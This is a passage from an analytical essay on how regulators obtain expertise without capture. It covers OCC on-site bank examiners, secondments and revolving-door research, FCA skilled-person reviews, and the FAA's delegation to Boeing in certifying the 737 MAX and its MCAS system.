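In 2013 the Comptroller of the Currency, Thomas Curry, invited current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore to review how his agency, the OCC, oversaw large and midsize banks. Jonathan Fiechter, formerly of the OCC and the International Monetary Fund, led the team. Its report (OCC 2013) recommended moving most resident examiners into shared OCC offices and continuing to station examiners inside banks "on a much smaller scale".

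The reviewers praised the examiners' knowledge, and the banks valued the frequent contact. The main objection was that examiners at one bank had too little contact with colleagues at other banks. The OCC moved each examiner-in-charge to another bank every five years, but some junior staff had stayed at the same bank for far longer. They might become too familiar with its middle managers, and might assume that its controls were adequate because they had never seen better ones.

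This last point matters most for an expertise gap because it applies regardless of examiners' loyalty. Even an honest, capable examiner who has seen only one bank's way of valuing a complex bond cannot know whether other banks do it better.

The review also found causes of leniency unrelated to where examiners sat. Some examiners hesitated to lower a bank's rating from 2 to 3 because the law automatically penalized banks rated 3. The number of unresolved MRAs at large banks had risen steadily since 2005, so examiners were evidently finding problems, but banks were not fixing them fast enough.

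The reviewers spent only nine days on site and said they could not analyse any area in depth. The OCC had picked the reviewers' countries partly because the large banks there were among the safest in the world. That is a reason to listen to supervisors from those countries, but it does not prove that their staffing methods kept the banks safe.

The table shows what the OCC planned to do about the three main staffing proposals and what a largely similar team found in a follow-up review (OCC 2016).

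| Advice in 2013 | OCC's plan in 2014 | Position in late 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Move most resident examiners to shared OCC offices | Reduce the number on site over time, but assign as many examiners to each bank as before | Most examiners on bank teams still worked at the bank |
| Rotate all examiners between banks | Move large-bank examiners every five years in cities with several large banks | The new policy covered only staff outside the union's bargaining unit and did not ensure a change of bank |
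| Strengthen the central specialists, called lead experts | Expand the group from 21 to 100 people, partly with examiners from the resident teams | The programme was a success, although lead experts had no routine say in banks' ratings |

The OCC had made the most progress where it could add a new group and the least where it had to move examiners out of the banks. Fiechter had foreseen part of this difficulty. He told American Banker that some cities had one large bank and few other national banks, so examiners would have to fly in regularly.

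Joseph Otting, a former banker, cancelled the relocation in December 2017, in his second week as Comptroller. The agency cited the price of office space in Manhattan and the time examiners would lose travelling to the banks. Otting argued that rotation and other reforms already guarded against capture. About 65 percent of the large-bank examiners still worked on site, the same share as two years earlier, and their number had grown from 430 to 517. The New York Fed had a similar plan for most of its roughly 200 resident examiners, but only a few had moved.

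In July 2026 the bank regulators restricted how highly sensitive examination data is sent and stored, and named on-site review as an alternative (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). This gives examiners a new reason to be at the bank. But in September Comptroller Jonathan Gould announced a limit on the number of days they may spend there (Sanneh 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). If both rules apply to the same bank, its examiners could lose access to some data as well as time on site.

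### What the statistical studies measure

Two studies with access to confidential supervisory data come closer to measuring how examiners affect banks. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser examined whether more attention from supervisors makes a bank safer. Supervisors spend more hours on banks that already look risky, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore used the Federal Reserve's division of the country into 12 districts. The five largest banks in a district receive more supervisory hours than their size, complexity and risk would predict. A bank that ranks fourth in one district may be no bigger than one that ranks eighth in another, so the researchers matched such banks and compared them.

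The top-ranked banks held safer loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. This is good evidence that supervisors' time is worth paying for. But the study measured how many hours examiners spent on each bank, not whether they worked inside it. The method also works poorly for the largest banks, where having examiners on site matters most. A bank the size of JPMorgan would rank in the top five of any district, so there is no lower-ranked bank of similar size to compare it with.

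*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, examined whether it matters who supervises a bank. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a schedule set in advance. Both rate the same bank on the same scale, so a consistent difference between their ratings must come mainly from the supervisors. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who then partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. More banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones.

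The study attributed the difference to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, their smaller resources. It found no evidence that they were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at banks. An examiner's toughness therefore depends partly on the agency they work for, which is consistent with Beim's complaints about head office.

This second design does not test the effect of stationing examiners inside a bank either, since both kinds of examiner visit periodically. A direct test would compare findings at the same bank before and after its examiners moved out, with their hours unchanged. The OCC's relocation plan could have allowed that comparison if the agency had carried it through.

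### Safeguards for examiners who stay

Without such a test, it makes sense to keep examiners inside banks for the access this gives them, while guarding against the known weaknesses. The simplest safeguard is rotation, which limits familiarity and lets examiners compare banks. But with each move, the supervisor loses knowledge of a bank built up over years, so a five-year rotation is a compromise. To limit this loss, the foreign supervisors kept a core team in place while others moved. They also advised the OCC not to replace a bank's examiner-in-charge and its lead experts at the same time. Rotation does little, however, if it covers only the person in charge.

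In central review, people outside the resident team check its conclusions. GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019) notes that different OCC staff review examination findings before the bank receives the final version. The reasoning is that a bank gains less from winning over one examiner if others must agree. But reviewers can remove harsh findings as well as restore missing ones, and Beim found that layers of review had diluted criticism at the New York Fed.

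The remedy is to keep a record of who changed what. GAO recommends that agencies preserve dissenting views, explain how they resolved them and let junior staff appeal against decisions they consider biased. In 2019 it found that the OCC did not require teams to document the internal discussions behind major decisions, and required them to delete drafts of key documents. The OCC agreed with only one of GAO's nine recommendations and disagreed with five. But a more recent GAO review found that the OCC's procedures include recording disagreements between examiners and supervisors when it considers escalating a concern to enforcement action, and that it generally follows those procedures.

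Comparing firms addresses the weakness that neither rotation nor a second reader fully cures. In a "horizontal review", one team examines the same issue at several banks. At one of the foreign agencies in the 2013 review, specialists spent more than 30 percent of their large-bank review time on such work. Bankers told the 2013 reviewers that they wanted more of it so they could see how their own practices compared. The industry has also complained that horizontal reviews can become open-ended searches for problems, and the Federal Reserve has now told its staff to stop them at large banks unless its leadership considers one critically necessary.

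## Do secondments and the revolving door bring regulators expertise or capture them?

An industry secondee is an accountant, lawyer or banker who works inside the regulator while still employed by a firm. The regulator gets someone who knows current practice, without having to outbid the private sector for a whole career. But it also gives someone who is also loyal to the firm a close view of how the regulator works.

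### Borrowed staff in Britain

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated British finance until 2013, took 32 secondees in one year from KPMG, Ernst & Young, PwC, two large law firms and the bank Standard Chartered. It paid nearly £500,000 for them, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA pay half a million pounds for firms’ secondees*. That is less than £16,000 each, so either most of the postings were short or the employers kept paying much of the salary.

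Both happened at the UK's business department, then called BIS, which published a list of staff borrowed from the big accounting firms. Most of the postings from 2011 to 2013 lasted between six months and a year, and one lasted about two months. The department paid part of the cost of most secondees and nothing for one. BIS was not a financial regulator, but it borrowed from the same firms as financial regulators did. A firm that lends people below cost presumably expects some benefit when they return.

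The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over from the FSA as the regulator of how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. It defended this practice in 2015, after a trade magazine found through a freedom of information request that 25 people had come to the FCA in 2014 from the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, KPMG, PwC and EY), while five had gone the other way. Accountancy Age's *FCA defends secondments with ‘Big Four’ accountants* (2015) reported that the FCA denied any conflict of interest. The FCA said that secondments brought in critical skills for a limited time, and that every secondee signed a code of conduct and a confidentiality agreement.

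The agreement does not stop secondees from using what they have learned once they return to their firm. They may also disclose general information about the FCA's policies and practices, as long as they keep its internal workings confidential. That distinction is hard to enforce, because someone who has spent months learning which explanations satisfy an FCA supervisor will remember them, and it is not obvious whether such knowledge counts as general practice or internal workings. The FCA's answer also dealt mainly with confidentiality, and did not settle whether an accountant would be as strict with a client of their own firm as with any other bank.

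A regulator can limit this risk by choosing what work secondees do. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British competition law, had 23 industry secondees in 2022/23. Thirteen worked in its legal services, nine for its chief economic adviser and one in enforcement, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. Lawyers and economists can still influence a case through their advice, but someone else makes the decision.

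The Prudential Regulation Authority (2026), the bank supervisor, also reports increasing secondments as one way of developing its staff's skills, in a year when it cut its budgeted headcount by 55 posts, or 4 percent. Some of these secondments may place supervisors in firms, from which they bring knowledge back to the regulator.

### Temporary employees in the United States

American financial regulators often ask outsiders to change employers. The SEC has run its Professional Accounting Fellow programme since 1972. The fellows join the Office of the Chief Accountant, which advises the SEC on accounting and auditing. The SEC's *Professional Accounting Fellowship Program* (2022) requires them to end all employment with their old firm before they start. They do the same work as permanent staff, such as consulting on difficult accounting questions and helping with new rules, but must stay out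 of all matters related to their former employer.

In March 2026 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, started a similar scheme to bring in auditors with recent practical experience (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Launches Audit Practitioner Fellowship Program*). Fellows become full-time employees for two years and work mainly on auditing standards, research and guidance. The PCAOB's *Audit Practitioner Fellowship* lists an expected salary range of $164,800 to $258,280 in Washington, and more in New York.

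This model costs the regulator a full salary, but the fellow no longer depends on the old firm for pay or an annual appraisal. Fellows may still hope to return to that firm, perhaps in a better job. Recusal also works less well for rules than for cases. An accountant can step aside from a case involving a former employer, but a new auditing standard affects every large audit firm.

### Experts whom the firm pays

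British regulators can also get expertise they lack by making the firm pay for it. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can require a report on a firm from an outside "skilled person", such as an accountant, lawyer, actuary or technology specialist. The FCA's *SUP 5 Reports by skilled persons* lists the regulator's own lack of expertise as one factor in deciding whether to use this power.

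The FCA sets the scope of the review and the timetable. The firm then usually proposes an expert, the FCA approves the choice, and the firm signs the contract. The expert normally reports through the firm, which can comment in writing before the FCA receives the report. The FCA can also hire the expert itself and receive the report directly, but the firm pays in both cases.

An expert who depends on the firm for payment, and perhaps for future work, has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the FCA's rules say the firm's contract with the expert must require the expert to tell the FCA about significant rule breaches and doubts over whether the firm can stay in business. The contract must also waive any duty of confidentiality that would prevent this. The FCA can enforce these terms directly. It can also ask for every draft the firm saw to find out whether the firm's comments softened the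 conclusions.

Before approving an expert, the FCA considers whether the expert is detached enough to be objective, for example when the review would cover the expert's own earlier work. But it accepts that a firm's existing auditor may sometimes be a cost-effective choice. This concession matters because an auditor who finds a serious weakness may have to explain why the last audit missed it.

The FCA used the power 31 times in 2025/26. The regulated firm appointed the expert in 26 of these cases, and 11 skilled-person firms did all the work. Twelve reviews concerned financial crime and only one concerned technology and information management. The 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million, but costs varied widely. Three of them, all in insurance, cost a total of £624,784, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26*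 (2026).

Direct appointment has remained the exception. The FCA hired the expert itself in 9 of 50 cases in 2013/14, according to its *Skilled persons’ reports*, much the same share as in 2025/26. It hired none directly for the eight reviews it commissioned between April and June 2026, according to its *Skilled person reviews*. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, hired one of four experts directly between March and May, according to its *Skilled Persons Reviews commissioned in Q1 2026/27*.

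Skilled-person reviews take little from the regulator's budget, and a spending cut does not end them. They do less to build the regulator's own knowledge, because most of what the consultants learn stays with them. The regulator still needs staff who can ask the right questions and notice weak answers. Direct appointment by the regulator seems worth the extra effort when the findings could lead to punishment. The FCA gives sensitive and urgent matters as reasons for it.

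### Two predictions about the revolving door

Sheila Bair, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the financial crisis, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they have regulated, according to PBS. Her proposal rests on a quid pro quo theory, in which officials go easy on firms that might later hire them. If that theory is right, officials who plan to leave should be more lenient than those who plan to stay.

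The rival theory predicts the opposite, because firms want to hire people who understand the rules and can deal with a tough regulator. An ambitious official therefore has reason to build up that skill and display it. Liberty Street Economics' *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015) describes a benign view in which the revolving door also helps agencies attract able staff. In a less benign version, called "regulatory schooling", toughness would not always serve the public, because officials favour needlessly complicated rules to make their own knowledge worth more in the private sector.

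### Is toughness rewarded?

The broadest test, *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014), used online CVs to trace about 25 years of job changes among 34,064 people who had worked for a US bank regulator. Moves between regulators and the private sector, in both directions, came to about 9 percent of the working sample a year. People who had worked at the same firms but never for a regulator changed jobs more than twice as often.

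The study found that more officials left for the private sector when and where their agency was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if they traded leniency for jobs. It measured strictness by counting the most severe public orders against banks, such as those that restrict a bank's growth. More people also joined when and where these orders were frequent, and that increase was about six times as large. The pattern held across states within the same year, so the national business cycle cannot explain it.

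This counts against a simple exchange of favours for jobs, but the test is crude. Banks want people who understand enforcement when enforcement surges, so departures could rise even if some of those who left had been lenient. Totals also cannot show whether an examiner was lenient towards one particular bank. The sample includes people who worked at the Federal Reserve without ever supervising anyone. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that the test is somewhat naïve and cannot rule out distortions at a finer level.

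deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, got closer to individual decisions. They traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by outcomes such as the money recovered and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole, the prospect of private work went with tougher enforcement, although there was some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Ability could explain part of the main result, because a very good lawyer will tend to win more cases and also get better job offers.

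Analysts at credit-rating agencies, which are private companies, face a similar temptation when they rate securities from banks that might hire them. Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, followed Moody's analysts who rated securitised debt in the decade to 2009. Those who later moved to investment banks had tended to rate more accurately than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time. The banks seem to have hired them at least partly for their skill.

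Shive and Forster (2017) found in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* that US financial firms tended to become less risky after hiring a former regulator, which fits the idea that they were hiring for expertise. The recruit may not have caused the change, since a firm that has already decided to be more careful may hire a former regulator for that reason.

### Favours to one employer

The evidence is less favourable on how officials treated the particular firm that later hired them. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared credit analysts' ratings of companies that later hired them with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. It found that the analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved.

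Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found much the same among US patent examiners. Examiners can be compared well because they have little say over which applications they receive, and colleagues in the same technical field handle similar ones. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other plausible employers. The extra patents received fewer citations, which suggests that they were weaker. However, patent examiners make many individual decisions with limited review, so the effect may be smaller in a bank supervision team, where several people review the findings.

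Timing may matter too. Lucca and colleagues cite Cohen's 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator. It found that commissioners who later took industry jobs voted more often for the industry's side in their last year of service.

The best-known figures on drug regulation show only how common it is for reviewers to move to industry. *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers* (Bien and Prasad, 2016) identified 55 people who reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry. The study did not compare their decisions with those of reviewers who stayed, so it does not show whether they had been lenient. It also covers few people in one specialty, where people who leave government have few employers to choose from.

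These findings conflict less than the two theories do, because an official can gain a reputation by being demanding in general and still do a favour for the one firm likely to hire them. Studies of overall toughness mostly find the first effect, while studies of decisions about a specific future employer find the second. The risk of capture therefore seems greatest when an official knows which firm will probably offer them a job and can decide something that matters to it.

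### Why a secondee is a different case

Almost all of this revolving-door research covers people who left a regulator for good, partly because job changes appear on CVs while secondments often leave little public trace. Its results do not carry over directly to secondees. A permanent official who wants to leave has to impress many possible employers, which rewards skill. A secondee already knows which employer to satisfy, and that firm may still be paying the salary and will decide on the next promotion. This gives the secondee a stronger incentive to protect that firm and less reason to impress the wider market.

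An FCA report on the Royal Bank of Scotland's unit for troubled business customers revealed a case of divided loyalty, the Law Gazette reported. A solicitor on secondment to the unit was still a permanent employee of a law firm, which paid the solicitor's salary. While acting for the bank on a customer's case, the solicitor asked the firm for a tender and passed it to the bank's manager. A secondee at a regulator might not be able to hand out work so directly, but could steer an inquiry or warn a client.

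However, a secondee's conflict of interest is visible from the start. A regulator that borrows someone from KPMG can list KPMG's clients on the first day and keep the secondee away from their files. It can't do the same with a permanent examiner, because nobody knows which bank the examiner will join in five years. So although secondments are riskier than ordinary employment if the regulator does nothing about the conflict, the risk is easier to contain.

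### Safeguards and what they cost

Recusal, which means staying out of decisions in which one has an interest, suits someone from a single bank. An accountant from one of the Big Four may have to stay out of decisions about a large part of the industry, because the firm audits some banks and advises others. Under an FCA policy on conflicts among its board members, it is unacceptable for a member to withdraw from so many decisions that the member is no longer effective. By that standard, a regulator should not borrow an expert who would have to sit out most of the work it needs help with.

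Limiting a secondee's decision rights can partly replace recusal, and it wastes less of the expert's time. The secondee can explain how a trading model works or write guidance, while a permanent official signs the finding. But whoever explains a problem also shapes the decision, so the limit is a formality if nobody on the permanent staff can tell when the explanation is slanted. Borrowed experts are therefore safest in an agency that already has some experts of its own.

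A cooling-off period bars former officials from certain jobs or contacts for some time after they leave. Under US law, a bank's senior examiner may not take a paid job at that bank for a year after leaving the regulator. This weakens the hope of an immediate reward, but it cannot stop confidential information from reaching industry. In 2016, Goldman Sachs agreed to pay the Federal Reserve $36.3 million after an employee who had worked at the New York Fed obtained confidential supervisory documents through a former colleague who was still there.

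Cooling-off rules also make a regulator less attractive to work for. Some US limits on the jobs federal officials can take after leaving apply only above a certain salary. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that an unusual number of officials earned just under that salary, apparently because some were willing to give up pay to avoid the limits. People who care that much about their future job options may not join an agency that limits them.

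Regulators already have trouble keeping such people. About 88 percent of those who started at a US bank regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only 64 percent of those who started in 2008 did. Lucca and colleagues found that the median stay was six years, and that people with a master's degree, law degree or doctorate stayed about two years less than others. They warn that limits on mobility could make it even harder to attract talent, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*.

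The evidence supports a short ban on joining a firm whose cases the official handled more than it supports a broad ban on industry jobs. The short ban addresses favours to a particular employer and leaves the rest of the market open, so officials still gain from being known as competent and demanding. Bair's lifetime ban covers only institutions that the person has regulated, but for a specialist who has worked on horizontal reviews of all the big banks, it would permanently rule out most of the obvious employers.

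A normal cooling-off period cannot apply to secondees, because they are meant to return to their old employer. The nearest substitute is to bar them from work involving the regulator for a time after they return. Firms would then gain less from lending people, and might lend fewer or ask for more money. For sensitive posts, the SEC's approach of having people leave their old employer first seems better, even though the regulator has to pay their full salary.

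Of the safeguards, disclosure should hinder recruitment the least, but British practice is patchy. In 2025 the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud, refused a request to disclose how many inward secondees it had, who employed them, who paid them, when they served and what they did, saying that this was personal data. When a member of parliament asked in 2023 how many FCA employees had worked in the sectors they regulate, a minister replied that the Treasury did not hold the information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Conduct Authority* (2023). The business department's list shows that an authority can publish employers, roles, dates and funding without naming anyone. In a small agency those details might still identify a person, but a yearly count by employer and department would reveal little about any individual and would let outsiders see how much a regulator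 depends on the firms it oversees.

That dependence can grow even if the SEC doesn't borrow more people. According to GAO, about 18 percent of the SEC's employees left in fiscal 2025, as did 23 percent of those in the Office of the Chief Accountant. If permanent staff leave while the number of fellows stays the same, the office will rely more on people who recently came from audit firms and may soon return to them.

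## What happens when an aviation authority lets manufacturers check their own aircraft?

Aviation authorities authorise some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of an aircraft on the government's behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. This is more common in aviation than seconding company experts to the regulator. Banks also have staff who validate the bank's own models, but those staff never give approval on the supervisor's behalf.

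### Three certificates

An American manufacturer needs the FAA's approval for an airliner's design, for its production system and for every aircraft that leaves the factory.

| Certificate | What it covers | How the FAA checks |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design of a model | Engineers review calculations and tests against the safety rules, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft |
| Production certificate | The manufacturer's ability to build copies that match the design | Inspectors audit the company's quality system and its suppliers |
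| Airworthiness certificate | One finished aircraft | An inspector examines the aircraft before delivery |

Type certification requires the most expertise. The National Academies' 1980 review, *Improving Aircraft Safety*, described the steps. After a manufacturer applied, an FAA team met its engineers to settle which rules the design had to meet and how the company would show that it met them. For several years the company designed and tested the aircraft while the FAA team reviewed the results. A board of senior FAA managers then authorised FAA pilots to begin test flights, and the board's chairman issued the certificate once the company had met every requirement. Manufacturers promised delivery dates long before certification and relied on the FAA's informal, interim decisions, so a late objection could be very expensive.

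A new version of an existing aircraft needs only an amended type certificate. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, the company must show that the changed parts, and any parts those changes affect, meet the rules. The FAA does not have to reassess the rest.

### Designees

Lockheed estimated that certifying one new wide-body airliner meant sending the FAA about 300,000 drawings and changes, 2,000 engineering reports and 1,500 letters. The FAA team for such a project had 20 to 30 professionals, most of whom also had other duties. Boeing expected to have about 4,000 engineers working on its 767 at the peak.

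The FAA therefore relied on "designated engineering representatives", senior company engineers who typically had 15 to 20 years' experience. The manufacturer usually nominated them, and an FAA regional director appointed them after checking their qualifications. FAA staff supervised their work for the agency, and the representatives had to follow the same requirements as FAA employees. Because they worked on the design every day, they knew it better than any government engineer could.

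The FAA kept the most important decisions for itself. Its staff chose the rules that applied, approved every failure analysis and every proposed test, watched the major tests and approved the flight manual.

The 1980 review called this system "not only appropriate but indispensable". It accepted that a designee might seem to have divided loyalties, but it saw four checks on the conflict: engineers value their professional reputation, the company needs a safe product, FAA staff supervise the designees, and the FAA keeps the critical decisions. The last two checks work only if FAA staff know enough to supervise and decide, and the review was much less reassuring about whether they did.

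### The warning of 1980

The National Academies set up the review after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979. Its committee found that industry engineers were more competent and up to date than those at the FAA. Some gap was inevitable in design details, but the FAA's senior staff also fell short on larger judgments. The committee thought aircraft were satisfactory largely because of the companies and their designees.

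Near the end of a project, designees delivered stacks of reports, and in most cases FAA staff gave them "only a cursory review". The staff checked whether a design met the rule and seldom asked whether the rule suited the design. Some kept to the letter of a regulation because they expected no support from their managers if they went further. The two regional offices that certified airliners reported that their engineers spent 60 to 75 percent of their time on other work. The office responsible for Douglas and Lockheed had gone nearly a year without a director or a chief engineer.

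The committee wanted a central engineering organisation that would start with 20 to 30 specialists and grow to include at least half of the FAA's 318 aerospace engineers and 50 test pilots. Its experts would examine a design at a few key points and concentrate on fundamental concepts. The committee argued that they could ask penetrating questions and examine a small sample of the data without knowing every drawing. Any overseer outnumbered by its industry could realistically meet this standard.

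The FAA's administrator had announced a smaller remedy in October 1979, a group of "national resource specialists" in fields such as advanced materials. Flight International later reported that the FAA had filled 17 of 18 posts. Its recruits included the former Boeing engineer who had led work on the 777's propulsion system, and Kathy Abbott, a human-factors specialist from NASA. Human factors is the study of how people work with machines, including how pilots respond when something fails.

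Under an FAA order, the most senior advisers are expected to have an international or national reputation and, typically, to have written fundamental works in their field, requirements closer to those for a professor than for an inspector. The FAA's *Senior Technical Experts Program (STEP)* listed 18 people in 15 disciplines in July 2025, including Abbott and a specialist in machine learning. The corps may once have covered somewhat more ground, since an archived FAA page mentions 21 disciplines.

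These advisers have probably kept some knowledge in the agency that it would otherwise have lost. But 18 people can't follow every project, and they can help only with the questions that reach them.

### From designees to the ODA

The FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme in 2005. Under it, the FAA authorised a unit inside a company rather than appointing each designee. The company chose the unit's members and managed them under an FAA-approved manual, and FAA staff oversaw the unit as a whole. At Boeing, the unit's tasks came to include approving design data, accepting parts that departed from the design and issuing airworthiness certificates.

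Two reasons for the change were to make the FAA's oversight more uniform and to reduce its workload. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2020) counted 4,173 certificates for modifications to existing designs and 10,340 approvals for new parts in the five years to 2017, on top of the work on new aircraft. At the end of 2025 the FAA had 72 ODAs and 1,889 designees in aircraft certification.

The ODA also put the company's management between the FAA and the people acting on the FAA's behalf. The FAA didn't know how many staff it needed to oversee the new units. *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, an audit from before the 737 MAX crashes, found that the agency's staffing model left out detailed data on each company's size, type of work and project complexity.

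The European Union Aviation Safety Agency instead approves a company's design organisation, which must have engineers who independently verify that designs meet the rules. The company may then approve minor changes itself. The agency still issues type certificates, and it decides how closely to examine each part of a project based on how new and complex it is and how serious a failure would be. The company's engineers act under the company's approval and do not represent the agency, which makes it clearer whom they work for, but their employer still has a commercial interest in delivering aircraft.

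### How MCAS grew

In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as an amendment to a design it had first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled. To make the plane meet the rules, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely fly. Flight tests showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so MCAS could now move it by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The software relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the wing met the air.

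Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, false readings from that sensor set off MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

The FAA had not examined the stronger version of MCAS in detail before the first crash. Early in development, Boeing had indicated that MCAS would seldom activate, so the FAA did not study it closely. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016, it submitted no documents detailing the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), which describes a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements did not.

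The most thorough technical account is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. They found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS's low-speed role. Many of the documents were revisions of ones written for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, while important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. The summary arrived too late to influence the design. FAA managers told the inspector general that manufacturers often submit safety assessments near the end of certification, according to Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

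The FAA also delegated approval decisions on the MAX to Boeing. It let Boeing's ODA accept about 40 percent of the project's certification plans at the start, and more as work went on. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated these too. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA gave Boeing's ODA final approval authority over MCAS late in the process, and that FAA certification engineers first reviewed the system in detail after the Lion Air crash. Some of them had not fully understood how MCAS worked until then. Delegation had seemed safe in 1980 because the FAA reserved every failure analysis for its own staff, but on the MAX it delegated this kind of decision as well.

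About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work. They had to judge the items the FAA had kept for itself and audit the ODA, so each one left them less time for auditing.

### Information, skill and pressure

The lack of information did the most direct damage. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if FAA specialists had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have opened a formal inquiry into this new use of the stabiliser, and that their involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This is a judgment about something that didn't happen, but it comes from people who certify aircraft for a living.

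Some of the failure to disclose information about MCAS was deliberate. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft flight crew manual during certification, so the board that assessed training was not fully aware of the system. Much of the rest seems to be the ordinary result of splitting the description of one system among many documents and sending them to separate groups.

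The FAA's own guidance contained a weak assumption, so more information alone would not have solved everything. Manufacturers took the guidance to mean that a pilot needs one second to notice a malfunction and three to react. In those four seconds, a faulty MCAS would move the stabiliser 1.08 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. A pilot who took just over nine seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees. The international team could find no studies behind the guidance, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer reaction times. The FAA had very few human-factors experts on its certification staff to question the assumption, and having Abbott among its senior advisers could not make up for that shortage.

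The international team also questioned a calculation in Boeing's safety assessment. The dangerous MCAS failure that Boeing had analysed could have a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular range of flight conditions, so the system itself could fail with a probability of one in ten thousand and still meet the limit. The one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests, and the team did not think it belonged in this calculation. The error was visible in the assessment, so an experienced reviewer with the full document and enough time could have challenged it.

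The evidence that pressure on Boeing's staff contributed is weaker, and nobody has shown that pressure led an engineer to approve MCAS against their own judgment. The international team reported signs of undue pressure on ODA engineers who worked on the MAX, and the FAA had made a formal finding about such pressure after interviewing members of the unit. The inspector general also found evidence of pressure in Boeing's ODA during those years, but none of it related directly to the MAX.

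Boeing's rules made it harder for engineers to raise concerns with the FAA. ODA members had to try to resolve a problem inside the unit before going to the FAA. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand a documented way of showing compliance, and then had to give the ODA a summary of the conversation. So even an engineer under no pressure to approve a system might have kept a doubt from the FAA.

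Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of pressure or interference, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The problem extends beyond Boeing. A whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had been responsible both for preparing General Electric engines to pass their tests and for testing them on the FAA's behalf.

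### Compliance as a defence

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argued that if a model that met the rules could crash twice in five months, the rules and the way the FAA applied them must be badly flawed. It blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it attributed to regulatory capture.

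The DOT Office of Inspector General, the Transportation Department's watchdog, found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But it concluded that the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS and had not made ODA staff independent enough. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary took a more favorable view, judging the certification process sound but in need of changes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Panel Calls FAA Aircraft Certification Process 'Effective,' Urges Enhanced Safety Measures* (2020). The safety record gave that verdict some support, since American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. But most of that record came from older designs, so it is weak evidence of how well the FAA could judge new software.

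The charge of capture is harder to assess. Under Carpenter and Moss's strict definition, the House committee would need to show that Boeing deliberately shifted the FAA's policy against the public interest. Officials can be deceived about a system without taking the industry's side. The decision to hand the safety documents back to Boeing is better evidence of capture, although a shortage of engineers could also explain it.

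### The repairs

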